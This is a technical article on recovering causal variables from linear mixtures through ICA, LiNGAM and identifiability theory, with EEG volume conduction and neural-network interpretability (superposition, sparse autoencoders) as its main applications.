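# Recovering causal variables from linear mixtures, and its use for finding features in neural networks

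## Causal variables, mixtures and the features of neural networks

In a linear mixture, each measurement is a weighted sum of several hidden quantities. Recovering causal variables from such mixtures means inferring the hidden quantities from the measurements, then finding out which of them cause which. A causal variable is a quantity that causes or is caused by others, and that someone could change without directly changing the others. Researchers who analyze brain recordings have long worked on this problem. More recently, researchers have applied the same ideas to artificial neural networks, hoping to learn which concepts a network represents and how those concepts affect its output.

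Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode measures a weighted sum of the activity of many brain areas (Hyvärinen, 2013, *Independent component analysis*). The head conducts the signals to the electrodes almost instantly, and they add up there (Delorme, Palmer and colleagues, 2012, *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar*). This makes the electrode readings poor causal variables. Weichwald, Grosse-Wentrup and Gretton (2015), in *MERLiN*, point out that it is meaningless to say that manipulating an electrode's signal affects a person's attention. The same claim about activity in the parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, is meaningful and could be tested by experiment.

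A language model presents a similar difficulty. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, every layer of the network computes a long vector of numbers, called the activation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that in large language models, the individual entries of this vector, called neurons, rarely seem to track one concept each. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. Such a neuron resembles an electrode in that its value may combine many things, and changing it may change all of them at once.

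### Cause and effect among three variables

Suppose that y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the activity of three brain regions, and that they obey these equations:

y₁ = n₁
y₂ = 2y₁ + n₂
y₃ = y₂ + n₃

Each noise term n represents the part of a variable that its direct causes do not determine. The noise terms are independent of one another and, in this example, have mean 0 and variance 1. Equations of this kind make up a structural causal model. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write them as assignments because the right-hand side produces the left. Solving the second equation for y₁ would be correct algebra, but it would not mean that y₂ produces y₁. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, which here gives y₁ → y₂ → y₃.

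An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. If an experimenter forces y₂ to the value 5, written do(y₂ = 5), then y₁ stays the same and y₃ becomes 5 + n₃, so its average moves from 0 to 5. Forcing y₃ to 5 changes neither y₁ nor y₂. Weichwald and colleagues define y₂ as a cause of y₃ if setting y₂ to some value changes the distribution of y₃. A softer intervention might double the variance of n₂ and leave y₂ free to vary. Datasets that share the same variables and the same mixing, but differ in their causal mechanisms or noise, count as different environments.

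Often nobody can intervene, and the only evidence of the causes is the statistical dependence they produce. In the example, y₁ and y₃ have a correlation of about 0.82, but they are conditionally independent given y₂, meaning that once y₂ is known, y₁ does not help predict y₃. When the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), a zero in the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, means that two variables are independent given all the others. Here the entry for y₁ and y₃ is 0, while the entries for the two neighbouring pairs are −2 and −1.

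Causal discovery means inferring the graph from data, often from conditional independences like this one. Even when the variables are known, these do not always determine the graph. Schölkopf and colleagues note that the reversed chain y₃ → y₂ → y₁ implies the same conditional independence, so that independence alone cannot distinguish the two chains.

Inferring the graph from independences also requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph rather than from a numerical coincidence. This assumption fails, for example, if we add a direct arrow from y₁ to y₃ with weight −2, so that y₃ = y₂ − 2y₁ + n₃. Substituting for y₂ gives y₃ = n₂ + n₃. The two routes from y₁ to y₃ cancel exactly, so y₁ and y₃ appear unrelated in the data. Weichwald and colleagues use an example of the same type, in which even intervening on the upstream variable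 has no effect on the downstream one.

### Linear mixtures and identifiability

So far the y's were there to be measured. In a linear mixture they are hidden, and the observed variables are

x = Ay

where A, the mixing matrix, holds the weights. For EEG, the entry in row i and column j is the strength with which source j reaches electrode i. Blind source separation is the task of recovering y from x without knowing A. If A is square and invertible, an unmixing matrix exists that turns x back into y, and each of its rows is a set of weights that picks one hidden variable out of the recordings.

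Finding that matrix is difficult because, for any invertible matrix R, replacing A by AR and y by R⁻¹y leaves x unchanged. The recordings fit both accounts equally well, so a separation method needs a further assumption to choose between them. A model is identifiable if, under its assumptions, unlimited data would determine the answer, always up to a stated ambiguity. Two mostly harmless ambiguities arise because x = Ay fixes neither the order nor the scale of the hidden variables. Swapping two variables along with their columns in A leaves x unchanged, as does doubling one variable and halving its column.

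Hidden variables cannot always be recovered from their linear mixtures. If they are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, any rotation of them has the same distribution. Moran and Aragam (2026) show in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* that infinitely many mixing matrices then explain the data equally well. Independent component analysis (ICA) avoids this problem by assuming that the hidden variables are independent and non-Gaussian. If the mixing matrix is also square and invertible, these assumptions determine the hidden variables up to order and scale.

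Moran and Aragam also distinguish statistical identifiability, which concerns the hidden variables and the mixing, from causal identifiability, which concerns the graph among the hidden variables. Neither implies the other. For example, someone who had recovered y₁, y₂ and y₃ perfectly might still be unable to tell the direction of the chain's causal links. *DSReg* (2026) uses the term linear identifiability for a weaker result, in which a method recovers the true variables only up to an unknown linear mixture, so each recovered variable may still combine several true ones.

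### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Neural network researchers call the hidden quantities features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers usually look for it as a direction in activation space, a fixed pattern across the entries of the activation vector. The word has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and lean towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron", though they concede that it is slightly circular. They also remark that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, whereas cat + car seems to be a mixture of features. An unmixing method has to make that intuition precise.

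The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. In Elhage and colleagues' version, an activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. This is x = Ay again, with the activation as x, the feature directions as the columns of A, and the feature strengths as y. The features can be complicated functions of the input text, because only the step from feature strengths to activation has to be linear.

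People mean different things by the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, and the weak version is hard to refute. They also describe a causal version for concepts with matched pairs, such as king and queen. It requires that the pairs differ within a shared subspace, that a linear readout can measure the concept, and that adding a vector to the activation can change the concept.

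Superposition is the representation of more features than the activation has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere, so one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Under superposition, A has more columns than rows, so no unmixing matrix can restore y for every input. Recovery must therefore rely on sparsity, the fact that few features are active at once.

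A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses that fact. It is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. Lee and colleagues describe the best-known result, a direction in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers increased its strength, the model's output shifted towards the bridge. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) gives the approach some theoretical support. It proves that, under certain conditions, an optimally trained classifier represents the true hidden variables up to linear mixing, which a sparse dictionary may then undo.

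| | Brain recording | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Observed x | Voltages at the electrodes | Activation at one layer |
| Hidden y | Activity of the brain's sources | Strengths of the features |
| A column of A | How strongly one source reaches each electrode | The direction of one feature |
| Size of y | Usually assumed to match the number of electrodes | Larger than the activation, if there is superposition |
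| A possible intervention | Stimulating a brain region | Changing the activation along one direction |

### How the fields met

ICA developed in signal processing. Jeanny Hérault and Christian Jutten introduced it in 1985, and Hyvärinen dates most of the basic theory to the 1990s, including the discovery that non-Gaussian sources make the problem solvable. Causal discovery developed in statistics and neighbouring fields, where researchers mostly assumed that the measured variables were the causal ones. In 2006, Shohei Shimizu and colleagues combined the two in LiNGAM, which uses ICA to infer the direction of the causal arrows between measured variables. In the same year, Ricardo Silva and colleagues published a method for learning causal structure among hidden variables in linear models.

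Brain recordings brought the two problems together in practice, because neuroscientists wanted to find both the sources and the influences between them. By 2012 they had many separation methods, and Delorme and colleagues compared 22 algorithms on EEG. But Weichwald and colleagues observe that if the sources in the cortex really were independent, as ICA assumes, there would be no cause-effect relationships between them to find. One reply, in *Neural Connectivity in Epilepsy as Measured by Granger Causality*, is that ICA removes only the dependence between signals at the same instant, so one source's past could still influence another's present. This reply works for causes that act with a delay, but not for samples with no time order. Weichwald and colleagues' algorithm, MERLiN, instead searches the mixture directly for an effect of a known cause.

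In 2021, Schölkopf and colleagues named the wider problem causal representation learning. Researchers in this field try to jointly recover hidden causal variables and their causal graph from observed data, such as the pixels of an image or the expression levels of thousands of genes. Much of this work allows nonlinear mixing, with x = Ay as the simplest case. Meanwhile, interpretability researchers were arriving at linear mixtures independently. Lee and colleagues count five papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025.

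The two vocabularies now translate into each other fairly easily, at least in theory. *Understanding Language Models 1* (Song, 2026) matches features with causal variables, circuits (small parts of a network that carry out a task) with causal graphs, and edits to activations with interventions. Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage because they can read and overwrite any activation exactly, which nobody can do with a living brain.

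Still, the translation assumes a good deal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) notes that causal representation learning assumes real underlying factors that generate the data, while calling something a "feature" in interpretability does not. According to the paper, an SAE finds a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the activations well, but this does not establish that the set is unique. It is also unclear what an arrow between two features would mean. A layer computes all the entries of its activation in parallel, so an arrow between features of the same layer cannot be a step in that layer's computation and has to describe how the concepts are related in the world or in the text.

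The requirement that a causal variable can change on its own is also hard to meet. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested features for concepts such as sentiment and tense, and found that steering one feature often affected many concepts, even in idealised settings. A direction can therefore be readable, and even useful for control, without being a variable that can be changed on its own.

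## How mixing hides cause and effect, and what one dataset can reveal

When each sensor measures a mixture of causal variables, the dependences between the sensors can point to the wrong causal graph. With three sensors, a single leak of one variable into another variable's sensor is enough to cause this error. More data of the same kind does not correct it, and undoing the mixing requires further assumptions or other kinds of data.

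### One leaking sensor

Take the chain y₁ → y₂ → y₃ again, this time with a weight of 1 on both links:

y₁ = n₁
y₂ = y₁ + n₂
y₃ = y₂ + n₃

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with variance 1. To find the precision matrix, write each noise term as a function of the variables, square it and add up the squares:

y₁² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (y₃ − y₂)²

The diagonal entries of the precision matrix are the coefficients of y₁², y₂² and y₃². The entry for a pair of variables is half the coefficient of their product. This gives the rows (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). The product y₁y₃ does not appear, so its entry is 0, which matches the lack of a direct link between y₁ and y₃.

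Now place one sensor at each variable, and let y₁ leak into the third sensor:

x₁ = y₁
x₂ = y₂
x₃ = y₃ + y₁

In terms of the sensors, the noise terms are x₁, x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₁ − x₂, so the sum of squares becomes

x₁² + (x₂ − x₁)² + (x₃ − x₁ − x₂)²

The −2x₁x₂ from the second square cancels the +2x₁x₂ from the third. The rows of the precision matrix are now (3, 0, −1), (0, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). The real link between 1 and 2 is missing from this matrix, which also has a false link between 1 and 3.

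Suppose an analyst unaware of the leak runs a causal discovery method that assumes faithfulness. Every pair of sensors is correlated, but x₁ and x₂ are independent given x₃. Only three graphs fit that pattern: x₁ → x₃ → x₂, its reversal, and one in which x₃ causes both x₁ and x₂. If the analyst also knows that x₁ comes first, perhaps because an experimenter randomised it, only x₁ → x₃ → x₂ remains. The last effect in the chain then appears to cause the variable that actually produces it.

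Whether the cancellation is exact depends on the strength of the leak. If x₃ = y₃ + cy₁, the entry for sensors 1 and 3 is −c and the entry for sensors 1 and 2 is c − 1. Any leak therefore creates the false link, but the real link disappears completely only when c = 1. At c = 0.5 the matrix has no zeros, so all three sensors appear linked and the method has no independence it can use to infer a direction. At c = 0.9 the partial correlation between x₁ and x₂ is only about 0.04, which a test on a few hundred samples would usually miss.

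The sensors violate faithfulness even though the causal variables satisfy it. With c = 1, the sensors obey x₁ = n₁, x₂ = x₁ + n₂ and x₃ = x₁ + x₂ + n₃. The graph for these equations has an arrow between every pair, so the independence of x₁ and x₂ given x₃ is a numerical coincidence. An argument that faithfulness is plausible for brain regions therefore does not apply to electrodes.

The same calculation works for any linear mixture. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives the general formula. If Θ is the precision matrix of the hidden variables and H is the unmixing matrix, the precision matrix of the sensors is HᵀΘH. Multiplying by Hᵀ on the left and H on the right generally fills in the zeros of Θ and may create new ones elsewhere.

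Mixing can also reverse the causal arrows that an algorithm infers. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) gives a hypothetical example using total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. LDL and HDL are independent, HDL causes one disease, and LDL causes another. A researcher measures both diseases and total cholesterol, but not LDL and HDL separately. The two diseases are independent, but they become dependent once the total is known. If a patient's total has risen and the first disease is absent, that is evidence for the second. Standard search algorithms infer from this pattern that the diseases cause the cholesterol.

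Casini and colleagues add that conditional independences alone are not enough to detect the mistake, because a genuine common effect of two diseases would produce the same ones. But a genuine common effect would normally have its own noise term, which a plain sum lacks. ICA can sometimes detect this difference if the noise is non-Gaussian.

### What it would mean to set a sensor

Intervening on a sensor is no clearer than drawing arrows between sensors. In the leaking example, forcing x₃ to 5, written do(x₃ = 5), has no definite effect on x₂, because x₃ = y₃ + y₁ and there are many ways to make that sum equal 5. An experimenter could leave y₁ alone and set y₃ to 5 − y₁, in which case the average of x₂ stays at 0. Alternatively, the experimenter could act only on y₁ and let the chain carry the change to y₂ and y₃. The average of y₁ would then have to be 2.5, and the average of x₂ would rise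 to 2.5 too.

Philosophers of causation call such a manipulation ambiguous. In the cholesterol example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. A doctor who knows only how much a treatment raises total cholesterol can't tell whether to expect more heart disease or less.

Holding the other sensors fixed does not help much. To raise x₁ by 1 without changing x₂ or x₃, an experimenter would have to raise y₁ by 1 and lower y₃ by 1 at the same time. In general, changing sensor i alone requires changing the hidden variables in the proportions in column i of A⁻¹. This is an intervention on a single causal variable only if that variable affects sensor i and no other sensor.

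The x's obey structural equations of their own, so one might question whether the y's deserve to be called the causal variables. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes considers pairs of particles on a line. Each particle stays put until someone moves it, and the two positions in a pair are independent standard Gaussians. One could also describe each pair by the sum and difference of the positions, which are independent Gaussians too. Moving one particle changes one variable in the first description but both in the second. Spirtes notes that whether an action manipulates a single variable depends on which other variables the description includes.

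*Green and grue causal variables* extends this argument to linear structural equation models and asks whether the available interventions, or a preference for simpler causal systems, could settle which variables to use. Interventions seem the better guide. If stimulation can change one brain region without directly changing the others, we have a reason to describe the brain by regions, but no similar reason to describe it by electrodes. Simplicity is less reliable because a model with no causal links can sometimes fit the same data.

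### Volume conduction

In EEG, each source's signal spreads to several electrodes, which researchers call volume conduction. Weichwald and colleagues warn that this spread can lead to wrong conclusions about how sources interact.

Mixing can create false links even when no source affects any other. Suppose three brain sources are independent and have equal variance, one electrode records s₁ + s₂, and another records s₁ + s₃. The two recordings then have a correlation of 0.5. An analyst who took this as evidence that two brain areas communicate would be mistaken, because the correlation arises only from s₁ spreading through the head to both electrodes.

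Volume conduction is practically instantaneous, so it cannot by itself make one electrode lag behind another when the sources are independent. Imaginary coherency therefore measures only the part of the relation between two signals that involves a phase shift. A nonzero value is evidence that some sources interact with a delay, but it does not identify those sources, because each electrode still records a mixture.

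### Independent Gaussian sources

Suppose now that the hidden variables do not affect one another, which is the easiest case for blind source separation. Let s be a vector of n independent Gaussian sources with mean 0 and variance 1, and let x = As. Take any rotation matrix U, meaning that UUᵀ = I. By the substitution described earlier, the sources s′ = Uᵀs and the mixing matrix A′ = AU give the same measurements:

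A′s′ = AUUᵀs = As = x

The new sources also meet every assumption about the old ones. Their covariance matrix is UᵀIU = I, so they are uncorrelated with variance 1. Because they are also jointly Gaussian, being uncorrelated makes them independent.

The joint density of independent standard Gaussian sources is proportional to exp(−½‖s‖²), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. A scatter plot of two such sources is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Unequal variances would not help, because A can absorb the differences in scale.

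*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) also explains the problem by counting. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution. With 64 electrodes there are 2,080 distinct variances and covariances, but a square mixing matrix has 4,096 unknown weights. A longer recording would make the estimates of those 2,080 numbers more precise but wouldn't add any equations.

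Principal component analysis (PCA) returns a single answer for such data by convention, choosing perpendicular directions that capture as much variance as possible. Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026), in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, caution that the components that explain the most variance need not be the hidden variables. PCA can still help find the subspace in which those variables lie.

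### Independent non-Gaussian sources

Non-Gaussian sources remove the freedom to rotate. For example, two independent sources with uniform distributions fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond. The two coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because when the horizontal coordinate is near the left or right corner, the vertical one must be close to 0. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presents ICA as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only up to the second order, the level of covariances.

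The identifiability theorem for ICA applies when the sources are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and A is square and invertible. Under these conditions, if an invertible matrix W makes the components of Wx independent, then WA has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and each column, so every recovered component is one true source multiplied by a constant. The theorem is usually credited to Comon, although Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

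Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for smooth densities, which also explains what is wrong with Gaussians:

1. Rescale and decorrelate the data so that the remaining uncertainty is a rotation. The candidate sources are then z = Us for some unknown U.
2. If the components of z are independent, the log of their joint density is a sum of functions of one variable each. All its mixed second derivatives are therefore 0, and its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal.
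3. That matrix also equals UDUᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix. Each diagonal entry of D is the second derivative of the log density of one true source.
4. For a non-Gaussian source this second derivative varies from point to point, so some point exists at which all the entries of D differ. At that point UDUᵀ can be diagonal only if U merely reorders the sources and flips some of their signs.

For Gaussian sources, every diagonal entry of D is −1 at every point. UDUᵀ then equals −I for every rotation U, so the condition excludes no rotation. A single Gaussian source among non-Gaussian ones causes no problem, because its constant −1 can still differ from all the other entries. If two sources are Gaussian, their entries are equal, and the condition can't rule out rotations that mix them with each other.

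The theorem treats the data as an unordered set of samples. For time series, Hyvärinen and colleagues note that other properties can replace non-Gaussianity, such as each source's correlation with its own past or changes in its variance over time.

### When the hidden variables cause one another

Causal variables that affect one another are not independent, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Their noise terms are independent, however. If B holds the weights of the causal links, the structural equations are y = By + n. Solving for y gives y = (I − B)⁻¹n, and therefore

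x = A(I − B)⁻¹n

The sensor readings depend on A and B only through the product A(I − B)⁻¹, so we can move a causal link from B into the mixing matrix A without changing any measurement.

Squires and colleagues illustrate this with two hidden variables. In one model, the second variable causes the first with weight −1, and the mixing matrix has rows (−2, 2) and (2, −1). The other model has no causal link, and its mixing matrix has rows (−2, 4) and (2, −3). In both models, the sensors' covariance matrix has rows (20, −16) and (−16, 13). The two models also give identical covariances in a second environment, where the noise of the second variable has a quarter of its original variance. Someone who prefers simpler causal graphs would choose the model without the link, whether or not the link is real.

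Non-Gaussian noise does not help distinguish the two models, since both contain the same noise terms. Squires and colleagues prove that identifying linear models of this kind requires data from interventions when the mixing is unrestricted. A single dataset can reveal more only under other assumptions.

One option is to restrict the mixing matrix. Several methods require some or all sensors to be pure children, which each measure only one hidden variable. Under non-Gaussian noise, two pure children per hidden variable can be enough to recover the whole causal graph. This requirement might suit a questionnaire with several questions about each personality trait, but it suits EEG poorly because volume conduction carries each source's signal to many electrodes.

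Another option is to assume nonlinear causal mechanisms. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data* (Welch, Zhang and Uhler, 2024) studies hidden variables of the form yᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes) + nᵢ, with nonlinear fᵢ and Gaussian noise, observed through an unknown linear mixture. The method uses the second derivative of the log density with respect to each variable. This derivative is constant for a variable that affects no others, such as y₃ in the chain, but varies for y₂ because y₂ also enters the nonlinear equation for y₃.

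The procedure looks for an unmixing matrix that gives as many recovered variables as possible a constant curvature. The remaining recovered variables then no longer contain the causal variables that have no effects. The procedure repeats the search on what remains, moving up the graph. If the mechanisms were linear and the noise Gaussian, every curvature would be constant, so curvature could not be used to separate the variables.

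In the chain, Welch and colleagues' theorem recovers y₁ up to scale, y₂ mixed with an unknown amount of y₁, and y₃ mixed with unknown amounts of y₁ and y₂. In larger graphs, a recovered variable may also contain others at its own level of the hierarchy. Counterexamples in the paper show that no method can do better under these assumptions. The theorem also assumes that the density is known exactly, and Welch and colleagues acknowledge that the second derivatives of a log density are difficult to estimate from samples. Their experiments use simulated data.

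### Levels of recovery

These results stop at different points, and a user has to know which point a method reaches. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) proposes a sensible criterion, that the remaining ambiguity should be small enough for the recovered variables to keep their causal meaning under intervention. Three levels matter most for linear mixtures. For the chain y₁ → y₂ → y₃, with unknown constants a to f, they are:

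| Level | Recovered variables, in unknown order | When one dataset can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Up to any linear map | Three different weighted sums of y₁, y₂ and y₃ | Always, if A is invertible, since the raw sensors qualify |
| Up to ancestors | ay₁, by₂ + cy₁, and dy₃ + ey₂ + fy₁ | Nonlinear mechanisms with Gaussian noise |
| Up to order and scale | ay₁, by₂ and dy₃ | Strong restrictions on A; for variables without causal links, independence and non-Gaussianity |

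Recovery *up to any linear map* is the linear identifiability described earlier. With it, a user can determine the number of hidden variables and predict any weighted sum of them, but cannot justifiably name a recovered variable, draw an arrow to it or predict the effect of changing it. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) observes that many methods, including a large class of deep neural networks, recover variables only up to a linear map. It proposes treating linear unmixing as a separate module in a longer pipeline.

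*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) defines recovery *up to ancestors*, in which each recovered variable is a weighted sum of one true variable and its ancestors (its direct and indirect causes). A variable without causes is therefore recovered up to scale. Theorems at this level usually also guarantee that the method finds which variables are ancestors of which. The user can then conclude that y₁ is an ancestor of y₃, but not whether y₁ affects y₃ directly or only through y₂.

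An ordinary causal discovery method can give the wrong graph when it is run on variables recovered only up to ancestors. The leaking sensors, y₁, y₂ and y₃ + y₁, count as such a recovery because y₁ is an ancestor of y₃, but their conditional independences put the last effect in the middle. The graph therefore has to be learned through the theorem's own procedure.

A recovered variable can be a clean measurement of one causal variable without being a clean target for intervention, because changing it may also alter others. In the leaking example, x₁ measures y₁ perfectly, but changing x₁ while holding the other sensors fixed alters both y₁ and y₃. Sensor x₃ is a contaminated measurement of y₃, but changing it alone changes only y₃.

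When variables are recovered *up to order and scale*, each one corresponds to one true variable. This ambiguity does little harm to causal discovery, because rescaling the variables multiplies the entries of the precision matrix by nonzero constants, so every zero stays zero. The user can interpret each variable separately and ask what intervening on it would do, although causal discovery may leave the direction of some arrows undetermined. The units and signs are arbitrary, so comparing the sizes of two variables, or claiming that one increases another, requires an outside reference.

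Some theorems give an intermediate result, recovering only blocks of variables. Each block is separated from the others, but the variables inside it are still mixed. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* treats each block as a causal module. A user could then reasonably ask how one block affects another, but not what a single coordinate inside a block means.

All these levels describe what unlimited data would reveal, and estimates from finite data can fall well short. Wu and colleagues tested their method on simulated gene-perturbation data with 11 hidden variables, 100 measurements per cell and 800 cells in each environment. They gave the method the causal graph and the intervention targets. When they also gave it the true mixing matrix, the recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true ones. When the method had to estimate the matrix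 too, the average fell to 0.60.

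## Separating sources by their independence

Neuroscientists often use ICA to unmix recordings before they look for influences between brain areas. But when the hidden variables influence one another, ICA recovers their noise terms instead of the variables. The noise terms are enough to reconstruct the causal graph if each measurement records a single variable, but not if some measurements mix several.

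### How ICA works

A sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than the variables that go into it. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that one can therefore find the sources by looking for the weighted sums of the measurements that are least Gaussian. A typical algorithm has three steps:

1. Centre the data by subtracting each measurement's average.
2. Whiten the data by replacing the measurements with linear combinations z that are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
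3. Rotate z until its components are as non-Gaussian as possible.

Whitening uses up everything the covariances can reveal, so only the rotation remains unknown.

FastICA, which Aapo Hyvärinen developed, is a popular algorithm for the third step. A tutorial by Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) describes it as one of the most efficient practical methods. It starts from a random direction w of length 1 and repeatedly replaces it with

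w⁺ = E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w

rescaled to length 1. Here E is the average over the samples, g is a nonlinear function and g′ is its derivative. With g(u) = u³, the algorithm looks for extreme values of the kurtosis, which is E[u⁴] − 3 for a variable u with mean 0 and variance 1. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 0. Many users prefer g(u) = tanh(u), which is less sensitive to outliers. After finding one direction, the algorithm searches for the next among the directions perpendicular to it.

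For example, suppose that two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that two sensors record

x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂
x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂

Both sensors already have mean 0, so centring changes nothing. Their correlation is 0.8. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, with variances 18 and 2, so dividing each by its standard deviation whitens the data:

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√18 = (s₁ + s₂)/√2
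z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Each z still contains equal amounts of both sources. Its kurtosis is −1, while each source has a kurtosis of −2. The two z's are uncorrelated but dependent, because whenever one is 0 the other is √2 or −√2.

If FastICA starts at w = (0.96, 0.28), its initial output is 0.88s₁ + 0.48s₂. For these sources and g(u) = u³, each update cubes the weights of s₁ and s₂ and rescales them, apart from a change of sign. The weights become 0.99 and 0.16 after one update, and 1.00 and 0.004 after two. The perpendicular direction then gives s₂. If the algorithm started at z₁, where the weights are equal, cubing would keep them equal and the algorithm would stay there.

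ICA can also identify the mixing matrix when there are more sources than sensors. According to *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024), the data determine the matrix if none of the sources is Gaussian and no two columns of the matrix are multiples of each other. But no unmixing matrix exists when there are more sources than sensors, as with superposition.

### What ICA returns when the sources cause one another

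If the hidden variables follow y = By + n and the sensors record x = Ay, then x = A(I − B)⁻¹n, as the previous section showed. This is an ICA problem in which the noise terms n are the sources and the product M = A(I − B)⁻¹ is the mixing matrix, so ICA recovers the noise terms up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian. The unmixing matrix is

M⁻¹ = (I − B)A⁻¹

Multiplying x by A⁻¹ undoes the sensor mixing and gives the causal variables y. Multiplying y by I − B then subtracts the part of each variable that its direct causes determine, which leaves the noise.

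To compute y from n, we would need to know B, but ICA determines only M. Any other acyclic set of causal links B′ gives the same M if the mixing matrix is A′ = M(I − B′).

In the leaking example, where x₁ = y₁, x₂ = y₂ and x₃ = y₃ + y₁, ICA returns x₁, x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₁ − x₂. These are n₁, n₂ and n₃. At least three models are consistent with this result:

| Model | Causal links | Mixing | Third sensor if the third variable is held at 0 |
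|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 1 → 2 and 2 → 3 | Variable 1 leaks into sensor 3 | x₁ |
| Unmixed rival | 1 → 2, 2 → 3 and 1 → 3 | None | 0 |
| Rival without causation | None | Sensor 2 also records variable 1; sensor 3 also records variable 2 and twice variable 1 | x₁ + x₂ |

The unmixed rival replaces the leak with a causal link of the same strength. All three models contain the same noise terms and give the sensors the same joint distribution, so non-Gaussianity can't distinguish leakage from causation. An experiment could, as the last column shows. If someone silenced the third variable and its sensor still followed the first variable, there would have to be a leak.

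This result clarifies an objection that Weichwald and colleagues raised to using ICA to find causal variables in brain recordings. The objection applies equally to ICA on a language model's activations. The components may be real and independent, but each describes only the part of a causal variable that its causes don't determine.

A component's weights can also be misleading. EEG researchers often plot them as a map of the scalp to judge where the component comes from. In the example, y₁ reaches the three sensors with weights 1, 0 and 1, but the ICA component for n₁ has weights 1, 1 and 2. Its map includes the activity that y₁ causes in the other two variables, so the source would look more widespread than it is.

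A similar ambiguity arises when the observed variables are causal but share sources. If a source appears in two variables, it may have reached the second directly or through the first. In *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021) derive the conditions under which the mixing matrix is enough to distinguish these routes. The conditions restrict which sources may feed which variables, so an analyst would need some reason to believe they hold before using the method.

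### LiNGAM

If every sensor measures exactly one causal variable, A is the identity matrix and the ambiguity disappears. The unmixing matrix is then I − B, which gives the causal links. This is the idea behind LiNGAM, which Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006) introduced in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*.

The remaining difficulty is that ICA returns the noise terms in an unknown order and scale. LiNGAM resolves this by assuming that the graph has no loops. Suppose we run ICA on clean measurements of the chain y₁ → y₂ → y₃, and the unmixing matrix has rows (0, −3, 3), (1, 0, 0) and (−2, 2, 0). The algorithm proceeds as follows:

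1. Reorder the rows so that there are no zeros on the diagonal. Only one order works here: (1, 0, 0), (−2, 2, 0), (0, −3, 3). This matches each noise term to its variable.
2. Divide each row by its diagonal entry, which gives (1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1).
3. Subtract the result from the identity matrix to get B. Its only nonzero entries are a link of weight 1 from y₁ to y₂ and another from y₂ to y₃.
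4. Find an order of the variables in which every link points forwards, here 1, 2, 3.

With real data no entry is exactly zero, so the algorithm chooses the row order that best avoids small diagonal entries and the causal order that leaves the least weight on backward links. Statistical tests then remove weak links.

Unlike methods based on conditional independence, LiNGAM can distinguish the chain from its reversal. It also does not assume faithfulness, so effects that happen to cancel do not cause errors. But it does assume linear effects, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes.

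Shimizu and colleagues found that the method works well on simulated data that meet these assumptions. With five variables and 10,000 samples, it kept 97% of the true links and added 7% of the absent ones. With ten variables and 1,000 samples, it kept 81% of the true links and added 22% of the absent ones.

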